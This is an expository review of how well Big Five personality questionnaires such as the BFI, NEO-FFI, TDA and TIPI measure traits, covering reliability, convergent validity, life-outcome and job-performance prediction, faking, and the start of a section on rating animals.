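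McCrae and Mõttus attribute the advantage to differences in what each index counts as error. The NEO's angry hostility facet has one item about bitterness and resentment and another about being quick-tempered. A person can be bitter without being quick-tempered, or the reverse. If these differences last, they lower the correlation between the two items, and therefore alpha. But each person will still give each item the same answer next month, so retest reliability counts this item-specific information as consistent.

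Mõttus and colleagues found direct evidence that such differences are real. They analysed German twins' self-reports and acquaintances' ratings of the twins, both collected twice, five years apart. They statistically removed everything that an item shared with its facet and broad trait. For most items, what remained was still stable and heritable, and different observers still agreed on it to some extent.

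Retest reliability can also miss errors, because a person can be consistently wrong. In a six-year study of neuroticism, extraversion and openness, Costa and McCrae found retest correlations of about .80 for both self-reports and spouse ratings, but the two sources correlated only about .55 with each other. McCrae and Mõttus attribute the gap, roughly a quarter of the variance, to lasting biases in how each rater sees the person. Adding items does not remove these biases, because the same rater answers every item, so they recommend adding a second rater and advise against very long scales.

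Revelle and Garner (2024), in *Revisiting old ideas for scale construction*, also argue for breadth. They compare broad scales of low or moderate consistency to fishing nets and narrow, consistent ones to spears, and argue that nets catch more. This is good advice for predicting behaviour, but a narrow, consistent scale is more useful for identifying which trait accounts for the prediction.

### Two items per trait

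The Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI) is an extreme case of this trade-off. Gosling and colleagues designed it to take about a minute. Each trait has two items, one for the high end and one for the low end. The agreeableness items, for example, are "Sympathetic, warm" and "Critical, quarrelsome". Gosling and colleagues avoided near-synonyms so that two items could cover as much of a trait as possible. They retested 180 students after six weeks.

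| | Alpha | Retest, 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .68 | .77 |
| Agreeableness | .40 | .71 |
| Conscientiousness | .50 | .76 |
| Emotional stability | .73 | .70 |
| Openness | .45 | .62 |

An alpha of .40 would normally be too low, but a two-item scale with that alpha looks weak mostly because it is short. That alpha implies a correlation of .25 between the two items, and nine items that correlated .25 with each other would have an alpha of .75, not far below the .79 of the BFI's nine-item agreeableness scale.

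Another calculation suggests that alpha underestimates reliability here. Random error limits how highly two scores can correlate, and the maximum is the square root of the product of their reliabilities (researchers use the same rule to correct correlations for unreliability). For agreeableness, alphas of .40 for the TIPI and .79 for the BFI would limit the correlation between the two scales to .56, but Gosling and colleagues observed .70. Retest correlations of .71 for the TIPI and .76 for the BFI give a maximum of .73, which is consistent with the observed value. The students completed both questionnaires in one battery, so a passing mood may have raised the correlation slightly, but probably not from .56 to .70.

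Shortening a scale doesn't always make it less valid. Gosling and colleagues cite work by Matthias Burisch in which self-reports on a 9-item depression scale correlated .54 with peers' reports, compared with .51 for the full 50-item scale. *Brief Versions of the NEO-PI-3* reports that the 60-item NEO-FFI-3 and a 120-item half of the NEO-PI-3 had lower internal consistency than the full inventory, but kept its factor structure and showed agreement between observers.

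A misunderstood item can distort scores more on a scale of one or two items than on a scale of nine. When Gosling and colleagues piloted a single item that read "Conscientious", students' self-ratings correlated only .22 with the BFI's conscientiousness scale, because many people weren't sure what the word meant.

McCrae and Mõttus raise a more basic objection, based on their account of item-specific information. A scale of one or two items probably reflects its particular items at least as much as the broad trait. If "Dependable, self-disciplined" and "Disorganized, careless" predict students' grades, the cause could be conscientiousness in general or merely tidiness, and researchers cannot tell which from the scores. McCrae and Mõttus would use such scales for broad traits only as a last resort, and would treat any finding as tentative until somebody confirmed it with the full-length scale.

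Gosling and colleagues are nearly as cautious. They offer the TIPI for studies that need a very short measure, have another main topic, or can tolerate weaker measurement. But even a study with another main topic can go wrong if it uses the TIPI to control for personality. For example, two items capture only part of conscientiousness, so researchers may attribute the effects of the unmeasured part to another variable.

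## Whether the three instruments measure the same five traits

High alphas do not show whether "neuroticism" on the TDA is the same trait as on the NEO-FFI. To find out, researchers give several questionnaires to the same people and compare the correlations between scales for the same trait (convergent correlations) with those between scales for different traits (discriminant correlations).

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

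*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed putting both sets of correlations in one table. The example below has two traits and two instruments. The numbers in brackets are alphas from the 829 Berkeley students, and the other numbers are made up.

| | BFI extraversion | BFI conscientiousness | TDA extraversion | TDA conscientiousness |
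|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI extraversion | (.86) | | | |
| BFI conscientiousness | .20 | (.82) | | |
| TDA extraversion | .80 | .10 | (.88) | |
| TDA conscientiousness | .10 | .75 | .15 | (.84) |

The .80 and .75 should be high because they are correlations between two scales for the same trait. The correlations between different traits on the same instrument, .20 and .15, should be low. The two values of .10 should be lowest, because those pairs of scales share neither a trait nor an instrument.

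Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Correlations between different instruments' scales for the same trait must be clearly above zero. They must also be higher than the correlations between scales that share neither trait nor instrument, and should be higher than those between different traits on one instrument. The pattern of correlations among the traits should also be the same within each instrument and across instruments.

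Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed these requirements. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, other pupils' ratings of courtesy and honesty had reliabilities of .82 and .80. But the two ratings correlated .74 with each other, while rated courtesy correlated only .13 with courtesy on a word-association test. The pupils had probably formed one general opinion of each child and used it for every trait.

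### The three instruments in 829 students

John and colleagues built a correlation matrix from the BFI, the NEO-FFI and the 40-adjective TDA. Measuring five traits with three instruments gives 15 scales, with 105 correlations between them. Fifteen of these correlations are convergent, meaning that they link the same trait on two instruments. Another 30 link different traits on the same instrument, and 60 link different traits on different instruments.

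The convergent correlations averaged .75, and the discriminant correlations averaged .19 in absolute value. The lowest convergent correlation was .62, and the highest correlation between two traits on the same instrument was .34. These results are very good by Campbell and Fiske's standards.

Random error lowers all of these correlations. To correct for it, researchers divide by the highest value that the two reliabilities allow:

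corrected r = r / √(alpha₁ × alpha₂)

For the TDA and the NEO-FFI, the average correlation was .68 and the average alphas were .84 and .81, so the corrected correlation is .68 / √(.84 × .81) = .82. John and colleagues report .83 because they corrected each trait separately and averaged the results with a method that gives high correlations more weight. The table shows their observed correlations, with the corrected ones in brackets.

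| | BFI and TDA | BFI and NEO-FFI | TDA and NEO-FFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .90 (.99) | .73 (.87) | .70 (.83) |
| Agreeableness | .75 (.93) | .76 (.99) | .66 (.83) |
| Conscientiousness | .79 (.96) | .80 (.97) | .75 (.91) |
| Neuroticism | .70 (.82) | .81 (.94) | .64 (.76) |
| Openness | .79 (.95) | .72 (.90) | .62 (.78) |
| Mean | .80 (.95) | .77 (.95) | .68 (.83) |

The correlations corrected for unreliability are probably a little too high. For extraversion on the BFI and TDA, the correction formula gives .90 / √(.86 × .88) = 1.03, but a correlation can't exceed 1, and rounding alone doesn't explain the excess. John and colleagues list .99 for this pair.

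One likely cause is that the TDA and BFI share some words. "Quiet" is a TDA adjective, and the BFI has the item "Tends to be quiet". A student's unusual reading of "quiet" affects both scores and raises the correlation between them. Alpha counts that reading as error, so the formula corrects for it even though it never lowered the correlation. The averaging method also raises the figure slightly. For each of the BFI's two pairings, a plain average of the five corrected values is .93, not .95.

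### What the remaining gaps mean

The square of a corrected correlation is the share of reliable variance that two scales have in common. For the TDA and the NEO-FFI, this is 83% for conscientiousness, 69% for both extraversion and agreeableness, 61% for openness and 58% for neuroticism. Random error cannot account for the rest, so the scales must differ in content. For example, the TDA's neuroticism scale gives more weight to hostility, and the NEO-FFI's openness scale includes values and willingness to try new things.

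These gaps are large enough to affect individual results. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of .64 means that about 72 of every 100 students in the upper half on TDA neuroticism are also in the upper half on NEO-FFI neuroticism. For extraversion on the BFI and TDA, which correlate at .90, the figure is about 86. Two unrelated scales would give 50. I would have little worry about pooling studies that measured conscientiousness with different instruments, but I would not pool TDA and NEO-FFI studies of neuroticism.

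Whether the BFI is closer to the TDA or the NEO depends on the trait, so John and colleagues also rejected Sarah Hampson and Goldberg's suggestion that it falls roughly midway between them. The BFI is almost interchangeable with the TDA for extraversion and with the NEO-FFI for agreeableness. For neuroticism it is much closer to the NEO-FFI, for openness it is slightly closer to the TDA, and for conscientiousness it matches both about equally well.

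John and Srivastava had found much the same in 1999, when they gave 462 Berkeley students the BFI, the NEO-FFI and the full 100-adjective TDA. The average correlations were .81 for the BFI and TDA, .73 for the BFI and NEO-FFI, and .68 for the TDA and NEO-FFI. The full TDA had a higher mean alpha than the short one (.89 against .84) but agreed no better with the NEO-FFI, which is another sign that the gap comes from content.

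The weakest trait differed between the two studies. In 1999 the TDA and NEO-FFI agreed least on openness (.56) and fairly well on neuroticism (.70). In the later study the two traits were almost level, at .62 and .64. Selecting 40 of the original 100 adjectives may have changed what the neuroticism scale emphasises, but differences between the samples could also explain a shift of this size.

### Does a habit of agreeing explain the convergence?

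Students who tend to agree with items might do so on every questionnaire, which could make the instruments look more alike than they are. To test this, John and colleagues fitted a factor model with the 15 trait factors and three acquiescence factors, one for each instrument. They assumed that acquiescence shifts all of a person's answers on an instrument by the same amount and that it does not correlate with the traits.

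People who tended to agree with items regardless of their content on one questionnaire tended to do so on the others. This tendency, called acquiescence, correlated .62 between the BFI and the TDA, .61 between the BFI and the NEO-FFI, and .43 between the TDA and the NEO-FFI. Controlling for it made little difference. The mean convergent correlation was .91, compared with .93 when the researchers corrected only for unreliability, and the mean discriminant correlation stayed the same.

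The small variances in acquiescence help explain why. The BFI's variance of .033 corresponds to a standard deviation of about .18 points on its five-point scale. After scoring, only .11 points of that shift remain on the openness scale, which has few reverse-keyed items, and .02 on the more evenly balanced agreeableness scale.

The small effect on convergence is specific to these students, who varied little in acquiescence. The effect could be much larger in a group where some people agree with almost every item.

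### One person's view, three times over

All three instruments are self-reports, and the same students completed them. A student who wrongly believes he is shy will score low on extraversion on all three, so the scores will agree even though they are wrong.

Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two measurements of a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measurements by methods that are as different as possible. Three self-report questionnaires are fairly similar methods, so the average of .75 is closer to the reliability end than the word "multimethod" suggests.

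A stronger test uses different observers as well as different questionnaires. McCrae and Costa (1987), in *Validation of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Across Instruments and Observers*, collected 738 ratings of 275 adults in a long-running study of ageing in Baltimore. The raters were friends, neighbours and co-workers who had known the adults for 18 years on average. The adults and their raters completed a version of the NEO and a list of 80 adjective pairs, half of them from an earlier list by Goldberg. The means below are calculated from McCrae and Costa's correlations for each trait.

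| Who gave the two descriptions | Questionnaires | Mean correlation for the same trait |
|---|---|---|
| The same peer | Different | .74 |
| The adult and the peers | The same | .46 |
| The adult and the peers | Different | .41 |

Changing the questionnaire lowered the agreement between adults and peers only from .46 to .41, a far smaller effect than changing the observer. The lower figures are probably somewhat too low, because the adults had completed most of the NEO three years before the other measures and the preliminary agreeableness scale had an alpha of only .56 in self-reports.

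These raters were describing somebody else, yet their .74 is almost the same as the Berkeley students' .75. So agreement between questionnaires requires only that a rater describe the same person the same way twice, not that people have a fixed image of themselves. McCrae and Costa note that such consistency does not show that the ratings are accurate.

For most traits, the three instruments record nearly the same self-description, though the TDA and NEO-FFI agree least with each other. The Berkeley data can't show how accurate that self-description is.

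### Why the five traits correlate with each other

Researchers originally conceived of the Big Five as independent dimensions, but the scales do correlate. Averaged over the three instruments, four of the ten correlations in the Berkeley data exceeded .20:

| Pair of traits | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | .26 |
| Agreeableness and neuroticism | −.26 |
| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | −.26 |
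| Extraversion and neuroticism | −.25 |

Some psychologists attribute such correlations to two traits broader than the Big Five. In 1997 John Digman analysed 14 sets of correlations among the Big Five and found two broader factors, according to the blog post *when personality psychologists are high* (2019). Colin DeYoung and his colleagues later named them Stability (agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism) and Plasticity (extraversion and openness). Others have proposed a single general factor of personality, according to a short review by Simsek, Koydemir and Schutz (2012).

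The Berkeley correlations only partly fit this scheme. Three of the four are consistent with Stability. But extraversion and openness, which together make up Plasticity, correlated below .20, and extraversion and neuroticism, which belong to different broad traits, correlated −.25.

A factor common to several traits can account for more of each trait's variance than any two of them share. This weakens John and colleagues' argument that the correlations are too small to support broader traits because two scales that correlate .26 share less than 10% of their variance. Corrected for unreliability, the three Stability correlations are about .31. If one common factor produced all three, each trait would load about .56 on it (because .56 × .56 = .31), and the factor would account for 31% of each trait's reliable variance, which is enough to be worth explaining.

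One possible explanation is self-enhancement, describing oneself too favourably. If respondents differ in how much they do this, agreeableness and conscientiousness will correlate positively, and both will correlate negatively with neuroticism. Delroy Paulhus and John showed in 1998 that such biases may explain at least some of the overlap. Stability would produce the same pattern, so we can't use correlations among self-reports to tell the two explanations apart.

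The wording of items may contribute too. Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues (2020), in *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor…*, found that both experts and laypeople could identify items about how competently somebody does something. The BFI's "Does things efficiently" looks like one. Answers to these items created a higher-order factor in well-established inventories and were best described by a general factor.

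*The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* compared the BFI-2 with two other five-factor questionnaires, one of them written to be less evaluative. After the researchers removed an evaluative factor from the BFI-2 and the third questionnaire, the scales of both correlated somewhat more strongly overall with the matching scales of the less evaluative one, as one would expect if evaluation had been obscuring the traits.

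The scales may also be impure. The blog post *higher order structure* argues that two scales will correlate if some items on one also reflect the other trait. For example, the NEO places warmth under extraversion, although it also belongs with agreeableness. In John and Srivastava's data, NEO-FFI extraversion and agreeableness correlated .25, and controlling for warmth reduced the correlation to −.02. Controlling for anything related to both traits would lower the correlation, so this doesn't prove that the scales are impure, but it shows that their overlap can depend on one narrow trait.

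### Testing the broader traits with several observers

If self-enhancement produces the correlations between traits, they should disappear when one rater scores a person's agreeableness and another scores their conscientiousness. *Towards understanding assessments of the big five* (2004) reports that self-reports of the five traits were stable over three occasions but moderately correlated with each other. Descriptions by the person, a peer and a parent agreed on each trait, but there was no evidence of correlation between different traits across observers.

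McCrae and Costa found a similar pattern in adults. On the NEO, self-reported agreeableness correlated .08 with peer-rated conscientiousness, and self-reported conscientiousness correlated −.12 with peer-rated agreeableness. The low alpha of the self-report agreeableness scale could obscure a weak positive relation but could not make it negative.

DeYoung reached a different conclusion in 2006, using BFI self-reports and ratings by three peers in a large community sample. Stability and Plasticity still appeared when he estimated each trait from what the ratings had in common. He also compared the BFI with the Mini-Markers and found that lower agreement between observers went with weaker correlations among the traits. If the correlations came mainly from each observer's own bias, lower agreement would be more likely to go with stronger correlations.

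John and colleagues reanalysed the same sample and found that correlations between one trait in self-reports and a different trait in peer ratings averaged .09, again ignoring minus signs. Nineteen of the 20 were below .20. The other was −.21, meaning that people who described themselves as more neurotic seemed slightly less agreeable to their peers. The average correlation between different BFI traits in the Berkeley students' self-reports was .20. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, the difference between the averages reflects what a shared method adds, so perhaps half of the overlap between traits comes from using a single rater. This estimate is rough because the samples differ and because chance keeps an average of unsigned correlations above zero.

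The statistical evidence for two factors is also weak. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality* reanalysed Digman's 14 datasets with methods its researchers considered more appropriate. In almost all of them, the two-factor model fitted poorly or gave improper solutions, which contain impossible estimates such as a negative variance. This may be partly because only two scales define Plasticity, and a factor with only two scales is hard to estimate.

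Researchers disagree about whether a 2009 study by Anusic and colleagues supports the two broad traits. Simsek and colleagues cite it as evidence for them, whereas *higher order structure* cites it for the finding that Stability could not be identified once the Big Five were modelled as latent factors. Simsek and colleagues also cite a twin study that found the two traits in three culturally diverse samples, but twin data would not rule out self-enhancement as an explanation for them if the tendency to flatter oneself is partly heritable.

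Researchers still dispute whether the metatraits are real or artifacts. In *Are the metatraits fact or artifact?*, DeYoung, Tai and colleagues (2026) try to rule out the alternative explanations with meta-analytic data and with American and Croatian samples. Marsh et al. have extended Campbell and Fiske's method to latent correlations, which exclude random error. For now, a correlation of about .3 between agreeableness and conscientiousness in self-reports is weak evidence for a broader trait, because self-enhancement could produce the same correlation. Ratings from a second observer would make the evidence much stronger.

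## Criterion validity in people

The simplest way to test whether a self-report is accurate is to compare it with a second observer's rating. Trait scores can be checked against outside criteria such as friends' ratings, university transcripts and supervisors' assessments. Correlations with these criteria are usually much lower than those between two questionnaires that the same person filled in.

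### Agreement with people who know the respondent

John and colleagues correlated BFI self-reports in DeYoung's community sample with the average rating from three peers. The correlations were .67 for extraversion, .60 for openness, .52 for neuroticism, .48 for agreeableness and .47 for conscientiousness, with a mean of .55.

The comparable figure for the NEO is the mean correlation of .46 between the self-reports of McCrae and Costa's Baltimore adults and their peers' ratings. There seems to be no equally direct figure for the TDA, and the nearest comes from the adjective pairs in the same study, which were based partly on Goldberg's work. Self-reports on these pairs correlated between .25 and .62 with the average peer rating, depending on the trait. The samples differ too much to conclude from these numbers that the BFI is the most accurate of the three.

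Averaging several peers' ratings raises the correlation, much as adding items to a scale raises alpha. If the ratings of any two peers correlate .40, a correlation of .55 with the average of three peers' ratings corresponds to about .43 with a single peer's ratings.

Agreement was probably highest on extraversion because it is the easiest trait to see. Friends notice who talks most at dinner, but they can only infer how often somebody lies awake worrying. Openness may rank high because people talk to their friends about books, music and ideas. Visibility doesn't explain the whole order, because agreement was slightly higher on neuroticism, which is largely private, than on agreeableness and conscientiousness, which affect how people behave every day. People especially like to think of themselves as kind and reliable, so flattering self-descriptions may lower agreement on those two traits.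 Friends also see only part of a person's behavior, and someone who is considerate to them may be curt with waiters.

Peer ratings are an imperfect standard. Friends have often heard the respondent describe himself for years, and some of the agreement between their ratings and his own may come from those descriptions.

### Life outcomes

Psychologists have linked the Big Five to dozens of outcomes, from marital stability to criminal records. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, Soto (2019) retested 78 of these links, with about 1,500 people in a typical test. He registered his hypotheses and analyses in advance. Of the 78 attempts, 87% gave a statistically significant result in the expected direction, and the effects were typically 77% as strong as the original ones. So the links reported in the published literature mostly exist, but their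 published sizes are somewhat overestimated.

The participants were 6,126 American adults who completed the BFI-2 online. Soto (2021), in *Do Links Between Personality and Life Outcomes Generalize?*, used the same data to correlate the five traits with 83 outcomes. The 415 correlations averaged about .17, ignoring minus signs. The table shows some of the 95 that held up for men and women, younger and older samples, and white and minority participants, both with and without statistical controls. The last column gives the values after controlling for gender, age, ethnicity and the other four traits.

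| Trait | Outcome | Correlation | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Acceptance by peers and friendship | .38 | .24 |
| Extraversion | Happiness | .37 | .14 |
| Agreeableness | Criminal behaviour | −.25 | −.13 |
| Conscientiousness | Criminal behaviour | −.25 | −.15 |
| Neuroticism | Happiness | −.57 | −.42 |
| Neuroticism | Depression | .34 | .24 |
| Neuroticism | Heart disease | .14 | .11 |
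| Openness | Interest in artistic occupations | .42 | .45 |

Controlling for the other four traits cut the average correlation by more than half, from .175 to .076, because the traits overlap. Extraverts tend to be less neurotic, for example, so part of the link between extraversion and happiness is due to low neuroticism. A researcher who measures only one trait will usually overstate its importance.

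The largest correlations in the table are the least impressive evidence of criterion validity. A neuroticism scale includes items about often being sad, so correlating it with happiness comes close to measuring the same thing twice. Respondents also reported the outcomes themselves, in the same survey, and anyone who describes himself too favourably on the personality items will do the same on the outcomes. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes* notes that the replicated effects tended to be larger when the original study used self-reported outcomes.

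A 2007 review by Brent Roberts and colleagues found that self-rated personality predicted mortality, divorce and occupational attainment. Mortality isn't self-reported, so flattering answers can't explain every link, though such correlations still don't show that the trait causes the outcome.

### What a correlation of .2 means

A correlation of .2 means that the trait accounts for 4% of the variance in the outcome (.2 × .2 = .04). Even an effect this small can matter in practice, depending on the decision the score is used for.

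Suppose that conscientiousness correlates .2 with grades and that both are normally distributed. About 56 in 100 students in the upper half on conscientiousness will also be in the upper half on grades, compared with 44 in 100 of those in the lower half. That difference is too small to be a basis for advising an individual student, but the average grades of the most conscientious fifth of students would be more than half a standard deviation above those of the least conscientious fifth.

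### Job performance

Employers have a direct interest in whether personality questionnaires predict job performance, so there is a large body of research on the question. This research shows how much an estimate of criterion validity can depend on statistical corrections.

Kepes and McDaniel (2015), in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, found a mean correlation of .16 between conscientiousness and job performance across 113 samples. Researchers usually correct this kind of correlation for the unreliability of performance ratings, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. If the ratings have a reliability of .60, a common assumption, the corrected correlation is .16 / √.60 = .21.

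The second correction is for range restriction. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, the employees' scores differ little from one another, and the correlation between scores and performance is lower among them than it would be among all applicants. Researchers can correct for this if they know how much narrower the employees' range is. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, showed that meta-analysts had applied the large corrections suited to studies of applicants to studies of current employees as well. About 80% of the studies tested current employees, whom the employer had usually hired by some other method, so the range of their scores was hardly restricted.

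*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), by the same researchers, gives a revised estimate of .21 for conscientiousness, compared with .31 in the standard 1998 summary. The other four traits range from .06 for openness to .11 for extraversion. Structured interviews are the best single predictor, at .42.

Critics have replied that range restriction can also matter in studies of current employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only if the original hiring method correlated above .70 with the new test and the employer hired no more than a tenth of the applicants. They think it implausible that the typical study met both conditions, and this seems right.

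Even .21 may be too high. Kepes and McDaniel found a mean of .19 in journal articles and .12 in unpublished work, and estimated that selective publication inflates the average by around 30%. A reduction of that size would bring .21 down to about .15. Validity also varies a lot between settings. The middle 80% of values for conscientiousness runs from .02 to about .40, so an employer who relies on the average could greatly overestimate or underestimate the validity in their own setting.

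If an employer hires the applicants who score in the top fifth on conscientiousness, a validity of .21 means that about 62 in 100 of those hired would perform better than the average applicant, compared with 50 in 100 if the employer hired at random.

Asking about behaviour at work rather than in general raises the validity of conscientiousness to .25 and makes it much more consistent across settings. According to *Consequences of adding context in personality assessment*, the gain is smallest when only the instructions mention the context, larger when each item has a tag such as "at work", and largest when the whole item describes the context.

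In Kepes and McDaniel's data, the NEO's conscientiousness scale, which asks about life in general, had a mean uncorrected correlation of .14 with job performance across 42 samples. Questionnaires written for the workplace averaged .19. Neither the BFI nor the TDA had enough samples for a separate analysis, so their validity for job performance is mostly inferred from their agreement with other conscientiousness scales.

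Conscientiousness predicts grades somewhat better than it predicts job performance. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2022), which combines 54 meta-analyses, gives .28 for academic performance and .20 for job performance. Extraversion shows the reverse pattern, at −.01 and .14. *Revisiting the big five–academic performance association* (Dang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 84 studies of university students. With the other four traits held constant, students one standard deviation higher in conscientiousness had grades about .20 standard deviations higher.

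### Comparing the instruments on outside criteria

John and colleagues' 2008 comparison of the BFI, the NEO-FFI and the TDA used no outside criteria. Other researchers have compared questionnaires against outside criteria, but none of the studies described here included all three instruments.

*The comparative validity of 11 modern personality inventories* (Grucza and Goldberg, 2007) tested how well each inventory predicted three kinds of criteria in about 700 adults: clusters of everyday acts, descriptions by people who knew the respondent, and signs of possible mental disorder. The inventories included the NEO-PI-R and Goldberg's 100 adjectives, but not the BFI. On average across the three kinds of criteria, most inventories predicted about equally well, although they differed on particular criteria.

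In *Comparative Validity of Brief to Medium-Length Big Five and Big Six Personality Questionnaires*, Thalmayer, Saucier and Eigenhuis (2011) tested the BFI and the NEO-FFI. They did not test the TDA, but they included the IPIP-50, 50 phrases that Goldberg developed using the TDA's adjectives as a benchmark. The participants were 227 Oregon students, most of whom let the researchers obtain their transcripts and disciplinary records months later. The researchers also recorded when each student arrived at the laboratory, how many Facebook contacts they had, and how long ago they had last received a text message.

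The numbers below are multiple correlations (R), which measure how well the five scales together predict an outcome after allowing for age and gender. The BFI-10 consists of ten of the BFI's 44 items.

| Outcome | NEO-FFI | BFI | BFI-10 | IPIP-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades after the study | .27 | .24 | .30 | .22 |
| Complaints about conduct | .27 | .25 | .25 | .31 |
| Punctuality | .22 | .27 | .28 | .22 |
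| Number of Facebook contacts | .38 | .38 | .35 | .35 |
| Time since last text received | .26 | .23 | .24 | .28 |

Because R cannot be negative, chance alone would produce an R of roughly .15 with five scales and about 210 students. The questionnaires' predictive power is therefore lower than the table suggests. Differences of .05 between questionnaires could also easily arise by chance in a sample of this size.

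With that allowance, none of the Big Five questionnaires was clearly better than the others. The ten-item version did as well as the full BFI despite its much lower alphas, which fits the earlier evidence that alpha is a poor guide to validity. The clearest difference was that questionnaires with a sixth trait, roughly honesty, predicted later grades better, with R between .33 and .42. What the NEO-FFI and the BFI leave out seems to matter more for predicting grades than the choice between them.

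### Single acts and averages of many acts

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that trait scores rarely correlated above about .30 with what people did in a particular situation. He concluded that psychologists had overrated broad traits and underrated situations. Many readers took this as a case against personality questionnaires.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is like a one-item test. Whether somebody arrives on time today depends on conscientiousness, but also on the bus, the alarm clock and the previous appointment. Over many days these other influences partly cancel out, while the effect of conscientiousness remains consistent. Epstein showed that people's behaviour on one day correlated weakly with their behaviour on another, but averages over many days were far more consistent.

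The calculation is the same as for averaging several peers. If a trait correlates r with each single act, and the acts correlate ρ with one another, the correlation between the trait and the average of n acts is:

R = r·√n / √(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Suppose that conscientiousness correlates .20 with punctuality on any one day, and that punctuality on one day correlates .10 with punctuality on another.

| Days averaged | Correlation with conscientiousness |
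|---|---|
| 1 | .20 |
| 5 | .38 |
| 10 | .46 |
| 20 | .53 |
| 50 | .58 |

However many days are averaged, the correlation can't exceed r / √ρ, which is .63 here. Averaging removes the effects of chance events on particular days, but punctuality still reflects more than conscientiousness, since somebody may be late every day because of an unreliable train.

Thalmayer and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. All four questionnaires in the table predicted the number of Facebook contacts, which builds up over years of meeting people, better than any other outcome. But the BFI predicted a single arrival at the laboratory about as well as months of grades. Grades also depend on ability and course choice, and averaging over more courses doesn't remove those influences.

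Epstein's reply also leaves part of Mischel's argument unanswered. A person who is talkative with friends and silent in meetings may have the same average as someone who is moderately talkative everywhere. The high correlations for averages also don't help predict one particular act, such as whether an employee will steal from the till tonight. The same distinction between average behaviour and behaviour on a particular occasion applies to tests of whether a language model's answers predict its behaviour.

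### Faking when the stakes are high

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who, unlike job applicants, had nothing to gain from their answers. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) cites dozens of studies showing that people can fake personality tests and do so when the stakes are high.

According to ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026), faking raises scores by about .44 standard deviations for extraversion and .59 for conscientiousness. If scores are normally distributed, a rise of .59 standard deviations would move an average person to about the 72nd percentile. If every applicant exaggerated by the same amount, neither their ranking nor the correlation between scores and performance would change. Faking causes problems because some people exaggerate much more than others, so an employer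 who hires the highest scorers will pick a disproportionate number of those who exaggerate most.

Personality questionnaires can be considerably less valid when people answer them as job applicants. In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues compared studies of applicants with studies in which little depended on the answers. Validity was .13 in the high-stakes studies and .17 in the others. In matched samples the gap was much wider, .12 against .27.

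Loy and colleagues attribute the gap to faking, but range restriction could also contribute, since an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. Kepes and McDaniel found the opposite pattern for conscientiousness, with a mean correlation of .24 among applicants and .16 among current employees. However, only four of their 113 samples consisted of applicants, so this result deserves much less weight than Loy and colleagues' 215 high-stakes samples. The small number of applicant samples also means that the familiar estimates for conscientiousness come almost entirely from people who already had the job.

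An old remedy is to measure social desirability separately, using statements that are flattering but rarely quite true, such as a claim never to have been rude to anyone. Psychologists then lower the trait scores of people who agree with too many of these statements.

Correcting personality scores for social desirability rarely helps in practice. A 1996 meta-analysis by Deniz Ones and colleagues found that social desirability scores were related to conscientiousness but not to job performance, and that removing their influence left the validity of personality scores essentially unchanged. In 1983, McCrae and Costa had used spouse ratings as the criterion and found that the correction did not bring self-reports closer to those ratings, and more often moved them further away.

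Correcting personality scores for social desirability does little to improve their validity, for two reasons. First, social desirability scales partly measure real traits. A person who is polite to nearly everybody will agree with many of the flattering statements, and the correction penalises that person for being agreeable. Second, the possible gain is small. Suppose that conscientiousness has a validity of .21, and that a social desirability scale correlates .30 with conscientiousness and zero with performance. Removing everything the two scales share raises the validity to only .21 / √(1 − .30²) = .22. If the two scales correlated .50, the validity would still rise only to .24. If the social desirability scale has any positive correlation with performance, the gain is smaller or becomes a loss.

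Subtracting scores on such scales from the trait scores achieves little, but an extreme score can still be a reason to ask an applicant further questions.

Preventing faking looks more promising than correcting for it. Methods include warnings, items with more neutral wording, and the forced-choice format, in which respondents choose between statements that are about equally flattering. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (Dunlop, Xia and Anglim, 2025) concludes that many of these methods have practical or statistical drawbacks, and that personality scores keep some useful validity despite faking. It calls for larger studies with real applicants, because students told to fake may not behave like people who need the job. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) cites research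 suggesting that many candidates already use AI to complete tests before hiring. If they do, their scores may not describe them at all.

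## What changes when the respondent is an animal, a child or a language model

When a student marks "Worries a lot" with a 4, researchers assume that her personality will be the same next month, that she understands the phrase, that she has seen enough of her own worrying to judge it, and that she belongs to a population in which some people worry more than others. The last assumption goes back to how trait words were chosen from the dictionary. John and colleagues recount that Allport and Odbert collected only terms that could "distinguish the behavior of one human being from that of another". Psychologists have already had to work without some of these assumptions when studying animals and young children.

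### Animals

Chimpanzees are individuals that last over time and differ from one another, but they can't read a questionnaire, so researchers ask people who know them to rate them. *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality* (King and Figueredo, 1997) reports ratings of 100 zoo chimpanzees on 43 adjectives by keepers, volunteers and researchers. Weiss, later a student of King's, recalls that King took 41 of the items from Goldberg, so the questionnaire is closely related to the TDA. Reliability across raters was .75 overall and ranged from .55 to .81 for single adjectives. Factor analysis gave six factors, five that resembled the Big Five and one for dominance.

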